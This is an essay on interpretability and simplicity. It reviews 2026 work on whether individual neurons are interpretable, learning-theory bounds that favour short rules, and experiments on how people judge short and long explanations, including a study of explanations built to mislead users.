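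In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original example in an image classifier, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now says no later neuron reads that combination. After the classifier's architecture was improved, with its size and training data unchanged, he found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

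Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks most apparent mixtures grew by association during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The audits are preliminary, and he acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the analysis includes.

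In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

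*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic) looks at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a Gospel author, and adds "John" to the output in both cases. The paper reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

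There is also evidence that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of dictionary features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier comparisons used the outputs of MLP layers, which mix many neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, with all other neurons fixed at their average values, about 200 neurons were enough to make the verb agree with the subject almost as reliably as in the full model. Removing those 200 almost eliminated the model's preference for the right verb. The test sentences followed four simple templates. The comparison may also have favoured neurons if the public dictionaries it used were too sparse.

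Neurons are part of the network, so using them introduces no reconstruction error and no dictionary that could contain invented features. But their descriptions can still be wrong, and none of these studies proves that a description holds for every input. Choosing which weak activations to ignore is also much like setting L0, and the number of neurons that matter may be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the group inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the increase in loss to at most 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The group has not yet tested the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main function.

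In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters writes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the findings apply to those labs' unpublished architectures. The reply also notes that researchers wanted to understand networks partly to anticipate their behaviour in unexpected situations, which is where the simplified transformers of Friedman and colleagues failed.

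## Choosing the simplest model that fits: what learning theory guarantees

Choosing a dictionary by its sparsity is a case of model selection, which means choosing between candidate models using limited data. Statistical learning theory studies when such choices are reliable and provides the best-known mathematical argument for preferring simple models.

### A class too rich or too poor

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of predicting whether a mango will taste good from its colour and softness. A shopper has tasted some mangoes and wants a rule for the rest. A rule's training error, or empirical error, is the share of the tasted mangoes that it gets wrong. The shopper can calculate this, but not the rule's true error, which is the probability that it is wrong about a new mango. The theory assumes that old and new mangoes are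 independent draws from the same source.

The shopper also has to decide which class of rules to consider. If each mango is a point on a chart of colour against softness, the shopper could consider only straight lines that separate good from bad. Even the best line may be a poor rule, which is called underfitting. If the shopper allows curves of any shape, some curve will fit all the tasted mangoes, including the odd ones, but it may do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. The true error of the chosen rule equals the true error of the best rule in the class plus the amount by which the chosen rule is worse than the best one. A richer class tends to reduce the first part and increase the second.

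A standard measure of a class's richness is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of straight lines on a chart is 3, because lines can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but can't split any four points in all sixteen. It is infinite for polynomial curves with no limit on their degree. It can also be infinite for a class with only one parameter, such as sine waves with an adjustable frequency. The central theorem of the field is that a class has a finite VC dimension if and only if a large enough sample brings the training errors of all its rules close to their true errors, whatever the source of the data.

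### A bound that counts bits

A related guarantee, which is easier to derive, uses the length of each rule's description. Suppose we write every candidate rule as a string of bits, using a code in which no string is the beginning of another. If we give a rule of b bits the weight 2⁻ᵇ, the weights add up to at most 1.

For one rule fixed before we see the data, Hoeffding's inequality says that the training error on m examples differs from the true error by t or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2mt²). But we choose our rule after seeing the data, so we need a guarantee that covers all the candidates at once. We therefore divide the total probability of failure that we will accept, δ, among the rules according to their weights. A rule of b bits gets δ2⁻ᵇ. Setting 2e^(−2mt²) equal to δ2⁻ᵇ and solving for t gives the margin for that rule. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability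 at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[ (b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ].

The bound holds no matter how we choose the rule. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the same proof with ln(1/δ), which is enough if we only need an upper limit.

The next table compares two rules for m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Rule | Training error | Penalty for length | Guaranteed true error |
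|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10% | 3.0 points | at most 13.0% |
| 2,000 bits | 0% | 26.4 points | at most 26.4% |

If we choose the rule with the best guarantee, we choose the short one, even if the long rule is exactly right, because the comparison uses only lengths and training errors. The long rule's penalty is large because there may be up to 2²⁰⁰⁰ rules of that length, and one of them could fit 10,000 examples by luck. Luck becomes a less likely explanation with more data, so if the training errors stayed the same, the long rule would have the better guarantee from about 55,000 examples.

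### Fixing the order of simplicity in advance

The bound depends on the code, and we can use any code, provided we choose it before seeing the data. For example, we could give the long rule the one-bit string "0" and put a "1" in front of every other rule's string. The long rule's guarantee would improve from 26.4% to 1.5%, while the short rule's would still round to 13.0%. Both codes give valid bounds, but under the new code the long rule counts as the simpler one.

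The bound no longer holds if we change the code after seeing which rule fits best. Any rule can be one bit long in some code, so we could claim a guarantee of low error for a rule that merely memorised the data.

Structural risk minimisation, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proposed in 1974, applies the same idea to whole classes of rules. We list the classes in advance, for example polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each a weight so that the weights add up to at most 1. We then choose the rule that minimises training error plus a penalty, which grows with the VC dimension of the rule's class and shrinks as the class's weight increases. The description-length bound is the special case in which each class contains one rule.

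Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that this justifies a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. A guarantee that the training error is informative requires restricting the class or penalising its richness. The guarantee also limits how much worse the chosen rule can be than the best one on the list, but the limit is looser if the best rule is in a rich or low-weight class.

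This is a good defence of the procedure, but it is little help in choosing which list to use. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory doesn't determine how to divide the rules into classes, and that a different division would have its own guarantees. No list can include every possible rule either, because for an infinite set of inputs the class of all rules is too rich for guarantees of this kind. Any advantage of the usual order, such as polynomials by degree, must therefore come from knowledge of the subject.

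### When the shortest description is a bad classifier

The minimum description length (MDL) principle trades accuracy for simplicity differently from the bound. In a form often used for classification, it selects the rule with the shortest total description of the rule and its mistakes. Listing which of the m training examples a rule gets wrong takes about mH(p) bits, where p is its training error and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). In the example above, the short rule takes 20 bits plus about 4,700 for its mistakes, while the long rule takes 2,000 bits in total. MDL therefore selects the long rule, although the bound favours the short one. Bayesian selection with a prior probability of 2⁻ᵇ for a b-bit rule gives almost the same result.

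Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, first presented in 2004, proved that both methods can settle on a bad classifier however much data arrives. In their construction, one good classifier competes with an endless list of bad ones. Each classifier reads its own yes-or-no feature and returns it as the label. With one choice of numbers, it works as follows:

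- A fair coin decides the true label of each example.
- The good classifier is wrong 20% of the time, at random.
- On the 30% of examples that are easy, every bad classifier is right.
- On the other 70%, each bad classifier guesses independently, so its true error is 35%.

In a sample of 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard. The probability that a particular bad classifier classifies all of them correctly is 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, but among roughly the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ on the list, one probably does. Describing that classifier by its position on the list takes about 7,000 bits, and it has no mistakes to describe. The good classifier has a short description, but describing its mistakes takes about 7,220 bits, so MDL selects the bad one. More data doesn't help, because both totals grow in proportion to the sample. The construction works whenever the bad classifiers' error rate is below H(0.2)/2, or about 36%.

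A full Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the classifiers instead of selecting one, can fail in the same way. The cause is misspecification, meaning that none of the probability models under consideration is true. The Bayesian calculation assumes that the best classifier's mistakes are random and unrelated to the input. If they were, an older theorem would guarantee that the method eventually finds this classifier. In a second version of the construction, the methods still fail even though the candidates include the best possible classifier for the data, which makes mistakes only on hard examples.

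The result depends on the code. If each position on the list took twice as many bits to describe, this construction would no longer work for a good classifier with an error of 20%, but would still work at 10%. Grünwald and Langford acknowledge that codes used in practice may avoid the problem, and that researchers have mostly applied this Bayesian method to classifiers with real-valued outputs, which their theorem does not cover.

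### Giving description length more weight

The description-length bound avoids this problem. With 10,000 examples, the penalty for the bad classifier's 7,000-bit description is 49 percentage points, so the bound guarantees only that its error is at most 49%. For a good classifier with a 20-bit description, the limit is about 23%. Grünwald and Langford proved that, with enough examples, choosing the classifier with the best bound gives an error arbitrarily close to the lowest available.

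Zhu and Srebro (2025) derived the exact worst-case limiting error of MDL in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*. If the best classifier has error L, the selected one can have a limiting error of up to 1 − 2^(−H(L)), which is 39% for L = 20%. They then multiplied the length of the rule's description by a factor λ, leaving the description of its mistakes unchanged. A λ below 1 makes overfitting worse, and any fixed λ leaves some excess error in the worst case. The excess disappears if λ grows with the sample, for example in proportion to the square root of the sample size. With 10,000 examples, λ could then be 100, which would raise the bad classifier's total to 700,000 bits and the good one's to about 9,200.

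The preference for short rules can also be too strong. If λ is more than ten times the number of examples, the method may keep choosing a short rule that is barely better than a coin toss.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a similar repair for Bayesian methods, called SafeBayes. In its linear regression experiments, the noise varied between inputs, but the model assumed it was constant. As the sample grew, the standard Bayesian method gave most of its weight to ever larger models. SafeBayes raises the probability of the data to a power, called the learning rate, which it chooses using the data. When the standard method is going wrong, SafeBayes tends to choose a small learning rate, which gives the prior more influence.

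### Networks that fit everything and still predict well

Deep networks often do well without following the classical advice. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe 2017 experiments by Chiyuan Zhang and others in which image classifiers learned to fit completely random labels almost perfectly, so training must be able to reach a very rich class of functions. But when the same networks learned from the correct labels, they had low error on new images, even with the usual penalties for complexity switched off. Researchers call this benign interpolation or benign overfitting. In some experiments, test error rises as networks approach the size at which they can just fit all the training data, then falls again as they get larger.

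A popular explanation is that many settings of the weights fit the data, and training tends to find a simple one. "Simple" may mean that the function is smooth, has small weights, or has a short description.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this uses the authority of Occam's razor to support a different claim. The classical theorems concern the richness of a class, and they hold whether or not the individual rules in it are simple. For example, if the long rule above had been one of only two candidates, one bit would have been enough to identify it, and its guarantee would have been 1.5%. The new explanations concern the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the language used to describe it. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity with accuracy as the classical theorems do for classes. Without one, they argue, the claim that simple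 networks predict well is an assumption about the world that still has to be defended.

### The case for a soft preference

Wilson argues that the theory has existed for decades. He recommends allowing a very flexible class of models and adding a soft preference for simple solutions, instead of ruling out complicated ones. His example is a polynomial of degree 150, trained with a heavier penalty on high powers than on low ones. It fits simple data with a simple curve and can also fit pure noise exactly, which shows that benign interpolation doesn't require a neural network.

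The description-length bound applies to such models because its penalty depends on the selected function, not on the size of the class. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a distribution over functions. To calculate a bound for a trained network, we can compress the network and use the size of the compressed file as b. Wilson cites a bound showing, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Wilson also cites bounds for language models with billions of parameters. Larger networks sometimes have better bounds because they compress to smaller files.

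Suppose a network makes no mistakes on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For the simple bound above to guarantee an error of at most 16.6%, the network would need a description of about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. Random labels for the same images contain about 166,000 bits, so any network that reproduces them needs a description at least about that long. The bound on its error would be about 107% at best, which guarantees nothing. The bound therefore distinguishes the two networks in Zhang's experiment, which the VC dimension can't do.

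Wilson also replies to the objection that description length depends on the language. A program that translates one language into another usually takes at most a few kilobytes, so changing the language changes the length of any description by no more than that. This answers the objection for very large datasets. With ten billion independent examples, an extra kilobyte adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the penalty. With 10,000 examples, a kilobyte alone would bring the penalty to 53 percentage points, so the choice of language could determine the result.

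### Where the two sides disagree

Sterkenburg and colleagues classify Wilson's bound as essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on description length. They accept that such bounds apply to a single model, but point out that the bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are also compressible, which depends on the data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) similarly describes PAC-Bayes bounds as capturing how well a learner's built-in preferences match the data.

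The two sides mostly answer different questions. Wilson is right that if a trained network fits its data and compresses well, a theorem guarantees that it will do well on new data from the same source, without assuming that the world is simple. The claim that nothing connects a single model's simplicity to its accuracy is therefore too strong, at least when simplicity means description length in a code fixed beforehand. But the theorem takes the compressed size as given, so it does not explain why training on photographs finds networks that fit and compress. Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the explanation must involve the photographs as well as the networks.

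They discuss several possible answers. The world may be simple, although that is a sweeping assumption. People may collect and organise data in ways that make simple patterns easy to find. Or the preference may suit only some subjects; they cite work by Damien Teney and colleagues in which the simplicity bias of ReLU networks was nearly ideal for classifying images but less suitable for tabular data.

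Wilson's claim is weakest for data with noisy labels, which is the most puzzling form of benign interpolation. Suppose that a random 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong and a network fits all of them. Its description has to encode the noise, which takes H(0.1), or about 0.47 bits, per example. The simple bound then can't fall below 40%, and the tighter version that Zhu and Srebro use can't fall below 28%, however large the sample. These bounds would not explain why the network's true error could be close to 10%.

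### Testing an explanation on new queries

An explanation of a network is also a model, and we can measure its error by how often it wrongly predicts the network's output. The main difference from a theory of nature is the supply of data. Anyone with a copy of the network can run it on as many new inputs as their compute allows, whereas astronomers can't produce more supernovae to study. The labels are also free of noise, because the network gives the same output each time it is given the same input.

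This makes the penalty for length largely unnecessary. Once we have chosen an explanation, we can test it on fresh inputs and apply the bound for a single fixed rule. That bound doesn't depend on the rule's length, and Sterkenburg notes that it is tight. If the 2,000-bit rule makes no mistakes on 10,000 fresh inputs, its true error is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, compared with a guarantee of 26.4% before the test. Fresh queries would also expose the bad classifier in Grünwald and Langford's construction, which has less than one chance in 5,000 of being right on 20 new examples in a row.

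We can also choose which inputs to query. If a short explanation and a long one both fit everything so far, the most useful inputs are those where they disagree, because running the network on one of them shows that at least one explanation is wrong. For example, a single query at (0,1,1) rules out "copy x1" as an explanation of x1 OR (x2 AND x3).

Random queries support claims only about the distribution they are drawn from. For example, more queries with familiar bracket patterns would not have revealed where the simplified transformers of Friedman and colleagues fail. Even on the same distribution as the queries, a true error of 0.03% means an average of three failures per 10,000 inputs. Only a proof or an exhaustive check can rule out all failures.

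## How people judge short and long explanations

Apart from the statistical argument, the usual reason for preferring short explanations is that people understand them better. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) includes parsimony among five design principles and cites a survey of more than 250 papers on human explanation. According to *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025), most studies of sufficient explanations look for the smallest set of features because of a "widely held belief" that smaller sets are easier to interpret. Experiments on this belief have had mixed results.

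### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to act as doctors on a planet of 750 aliens. One alien had sore "minttels" and purple spots, which could come from a single disease that always causes both symptoms or from two diseases that cause one each. Without knowing how common the diseases were, 96% of the students found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. That is a sensible guess, because an alien is more likely to have one disease than two if all three are equally rare.

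In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 aliens, and the numbers for the other two diseases varied between eight groups of students. One group read that these two diseases affected 268 and 280 of the 750 aliens. If the two diseases are independent, about 268 × 280 / 750 = 100 aliens have both. The single disease would certainly cause the symptoms, and so would the other two together, so by Bayes' rule the odds are 50 to 100. The single disease therefore has a probability of about one third, but 67% of the group chose it.

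The table compares the students' choices with two calculations for five of the groups. The last column comes from a later experiment with 108 students, who saw pictures of aliens testing positive or negative instead of reading the numbers.

| Odds, one disease to two | Bayesian probability of one disease | The same with its odds multiplied by 4 | Chose one disease (numbers) | Chose one disease (pictures) |
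|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 47% | 78% | 89% | 59% |
| 2:3 | 40% | 73% | 61% | not tested |
| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 29% | 39% | 41% |

The students responded to the frequencies, but most stopped choosing the single disease only when its odds fell to somewhere between 1:2 and 1:10. Lombrozo estimated that they treated the single disease as about four times as likely as the frequencies implied, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 6. This estimate assumes that a group's choices split in proportion to the probabilities. A student who always picked the likelier explanation would never choose the single disease at 1:2, so the factor of four describes the group and may not match what any one student believed.

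After choosing, the students who had seen pictures estimated how common each disease was. The single disease affected 6.7% of the aliens. At odds of 1:2, students who had chosen it estimated 19% on average, and the others 8%. At 1:10, the averages were 29% and 10%. The gap at 1:10 was not statistically significant by itself, but the effect was clear when Lombrozo combined the 1:2 and 1:10 groups. There was no such difference at 15:1 or 9:10, or in the estimates for the other two diseases.

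Lombrozo concludes that committing to the simple explanation distorted the students' memory of how common the single disease was. But the memory errors could have come first and led to the choice, since nobody gave an estimate before choosing. At 1:2, about 13% of aliens had both of the other diseases, so a student who already remembered 19% for the single disease would have been right to choose it. Lombrozo replies that unrelated memory errors should have appeared at all the odds. But at favourable odds, students with accurate memories choose the single disease too, which would hide the difference. Faulty memory can't explain all the choices of the single disease, because at 1:10 the pair affected about 67% of aliens, far more than the 29% remembered for the single disease.

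A final experiment used odds of 2:3 and told some students that about 73 aliens had both diseases. Only 17% of them chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had to work out the number themselves. Among students who weren't given the number, asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one lowered the share only to 46%. People therefore seem to use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they haven't calculated, and most stop doing so when someone gives them the figure.

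The preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes produce the effects. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the preference strongest when people chose between one cause and two causes for two independent effects, as in the alien experiments. It was modest when two causes jointly produced one effect, and it reversed under a third causal structure.

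### A Bayesian account of the preference

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that preferences like these are parts of a Bayesian calculation. They take the logarithm of the probability of an explanation E, given the facts x₁, …, x_n, and split it into a sum. Apart from a constant,

log p(E | x) = Σ log p(x_i | E) + log [ p(x | E) / Π p(x_i | E) ] + theoretical values + context.

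"Descriptiveness", Σ log p(x_i | E), measures how well the explanation predicts each fact separately. "Co-explanation", the logarithm of the ratio, measures how much better it predicts the facts together than separately. Suppose an explanation gives each of two symptoms a probability of ½ and implies that they always occur together. If the symptoms were independent, their joint probability would be ¼, but the explanation makes it ½, so co-explanation doubles the likelihood. The other two terms make up the prior, which does not depend on the facts. Simplicity is one of the theoretical values.

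In this framework, the students applied a fixed penalty to the explanation with an extra cause. The penalty has the form of a Bayesian prior, but the wrong one for this problem. Multiplying 268/750 by 280/750 already lowers the probability of having two diseases, so a further factor of four penalizes the second disease twice. The penalty would be easier to defend if the frequencies were unknown, as they often are outside a laboratory.

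Wojtowicz and DeDeo let the appropriate measure of simplicity depend on context, so we can write almost any consistent preference for short explanations as a prior. This makes the framework good at classifying preferences. For example, they suggest that a conspiracy theorist may value co-explanation too much and simplicity too little. But the framework can't establish that a particular preference leads to the truth. They also point out that simple explanations are easier to remember and teach. This is a good reason to want simple explanations, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

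### Rule lists that hide what a model uses

People may also trust a model because of a short explanation that omits what they would object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to decide whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender, ignored jail terms and missed court dates, and was right about 83% of defendants in the test data.

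The model was itself a set of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to people directly. To explain it, they adapted a method that searches for a few short rules that agree closely with a model, adding the ability to exclude or favour particular features. Of the 47 students, 41 saw either the model or one of three rule lists, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

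| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| List with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| List with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| List with only the wanted features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 70% is hard to attribute to chance. The reasons the students gave also mostly concerned race and gender. They trusted the misleading lists despite a warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

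Agreement of 98.2% means that the list and the model give the same answer for about 98 of every 100 similar defendants, but they may use different features to reach it. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect agreement can mislead, using two features, x1 and x2, that are always equal in the data. The model returns 1 when x2 is at least 0, but the explanation gives the same rule for x1. More data from the same source would never reveal the error. A verifier that considered inputs outside the data would find a counterexample, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = −1.

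High agreement gives some information about outcomes. A court that followed the most trusted list would have made almost the same risk classifications as the biased model. Someone who cares about how a model treats different groups, not only which features it uses, would also need to check how the list treats those groups.

The problem is that many lists fit almost equally well when features are correlated, and neither brevity nor agreement favours the one that uses the model's own features. The study does not show that shortness itself misled anyone, since the method also limited the length of the list that included race and gender. Six other students could explore several explanations, including how the model treated different races and genders, and only one of them trusted the model.

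### When longer rules seem more plausible

People do not always find short rules more convincing. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, paid online workers to compare pairs of rules about mushrooms, traffic deaths, quality of life in cities, and films. In most pairs, the short and long rules were about equally accurate and covered similar numbers of cases. For example, one short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its smell, while the long rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

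The workers made 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs. Longer rules seemed more plausible for mushrooms and cities, where the correlation between extra length and plausibility was 0.37 and 0.20, respectively. The correlation was close to zero for traffic (0.05) and films (−0.01). Shorter rules had no significant advantage in any of the four domains.

Some workers may have misread "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, so a longer list can sound broader. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the comparison with workers who had to pass questions on the logical meaning of "and". The correlation disappeared for cities but was still 0.28 for mushrooms. The extra questions also raised the failure rate on the entry quiz from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the two groups of workers may have differed in other ways.

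Researchers have related the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But preferring a longer rule is not always an example of this fallacy. Adding a condition to the "if" part of a rule makes it a weaker claim, so a true rule stays true. Similarly, a sufficient explanation stays sufficient when a feature is added.

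Another experiment revealed a worse reason for preferring longer rules. Some workers who judged rules about films saw how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. They tended to prefer rules with higher percentages, but the number of films had no significant effect. For example, one rule predicted that English-language films would have bad ratings, which was true of 518 out of 995 (52%). A longer rule, limited to English-language films from 2010, was right for 29 out of 55 (53%), but a percentage based on so few films is much less reliable.

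Familiarity with the subject may also matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students found larger models easier to understand for data about labour, a subject they knew, and smaller ones easier to understand for data about contact lenses. In a 1993 study, doctors rejected rules because they seemed too short.

### Whether shorter explanations help people predict a model

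Other studies test what people can do with an explanation, since a plausible explanation is not necessarily useful. A 2018 study of 100 people found that larger explanations made participants slower and less satisfied, according to the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025).

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, found no benefit from shorter explanations. They showed 796 people explanations of two models that predict the price of Airbnb listings and asked which model would be more accurate. The explanations were bar charts of 1 to 19 features, and the number of features had no detectable effect. People chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP scores and 54.8% with placebo charts of random bars. With two simple linear models, they were right 50.9%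 and 54.2% of the time, so simpler models did not help either.

Dinu and colleagues contrast this result with earlier work in which people were better at predicting a model's output when the model used fewer features. The results are compatible, because a short list of features can make a model's output easier to calculate without making its mistakes easier to notice.

More recent studies also give little support for using length as a general measure of usefulness. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small screens. It found that structured explanations let people act faster than unstructured text did, but made no significant difference to their understanding.

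The best recent evidence in favour of compactness comes from *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026). People predicted algorithms with 85% accuracy when the underlying idea was available (already familiar), compact (a single concept) and aligned (applied by the algorithm much as a person would apply it), compared with 54% for the other algorithms. Most algorithms that lacked even one of these properties were about as hard to predict as the baseline, so compactness alone was not enough.

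*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What a correct explanation does for its reader

No published study appears to give people certified explanations and test their predictions. The nearest substitute is *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that controlled how correct the explanations were. In it, 200 people saw jagged curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether they contained a hidden peak or a hidden valley. Natural-looking bumps of similar size made the peak or valley hard to find without help.

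A coloured band marked the part of the curve that supposedly determined the AI's answer. For one group it covered the peak or valley exactly, and for the others it was partly in the wrong place. The band's size and appearance stayed the same, so the explanations differed in correctness but not in length. After 20 practice curves with feedback, each person predicted the AI's answer for 20 more, with a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly.

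| Overlap of the band with the true location | Mean accuracy | People who described the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between explanations that were 100% and 85% correct was inconclusive, but 70% was clearly worse than either. Errors can therefore remove most of an explanation's value, which is a practical argument for certificates. But many people stayed near chance even when the band was exactly right. People's ratings of the explanations matched their own accuracy only when the band was exactly right, so those given a faulty band could not reliably tell how little it had helped them.

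The band, like a certified set of pixels, shows people where to look but not what to look for. Explanations with more information may work better. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature scores with two kinds of counterfactual explanation, which describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction. A point counterfactual gives one new value, such as an income of £40,000, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as £40,000 to £50,000. Only the intervals significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation.
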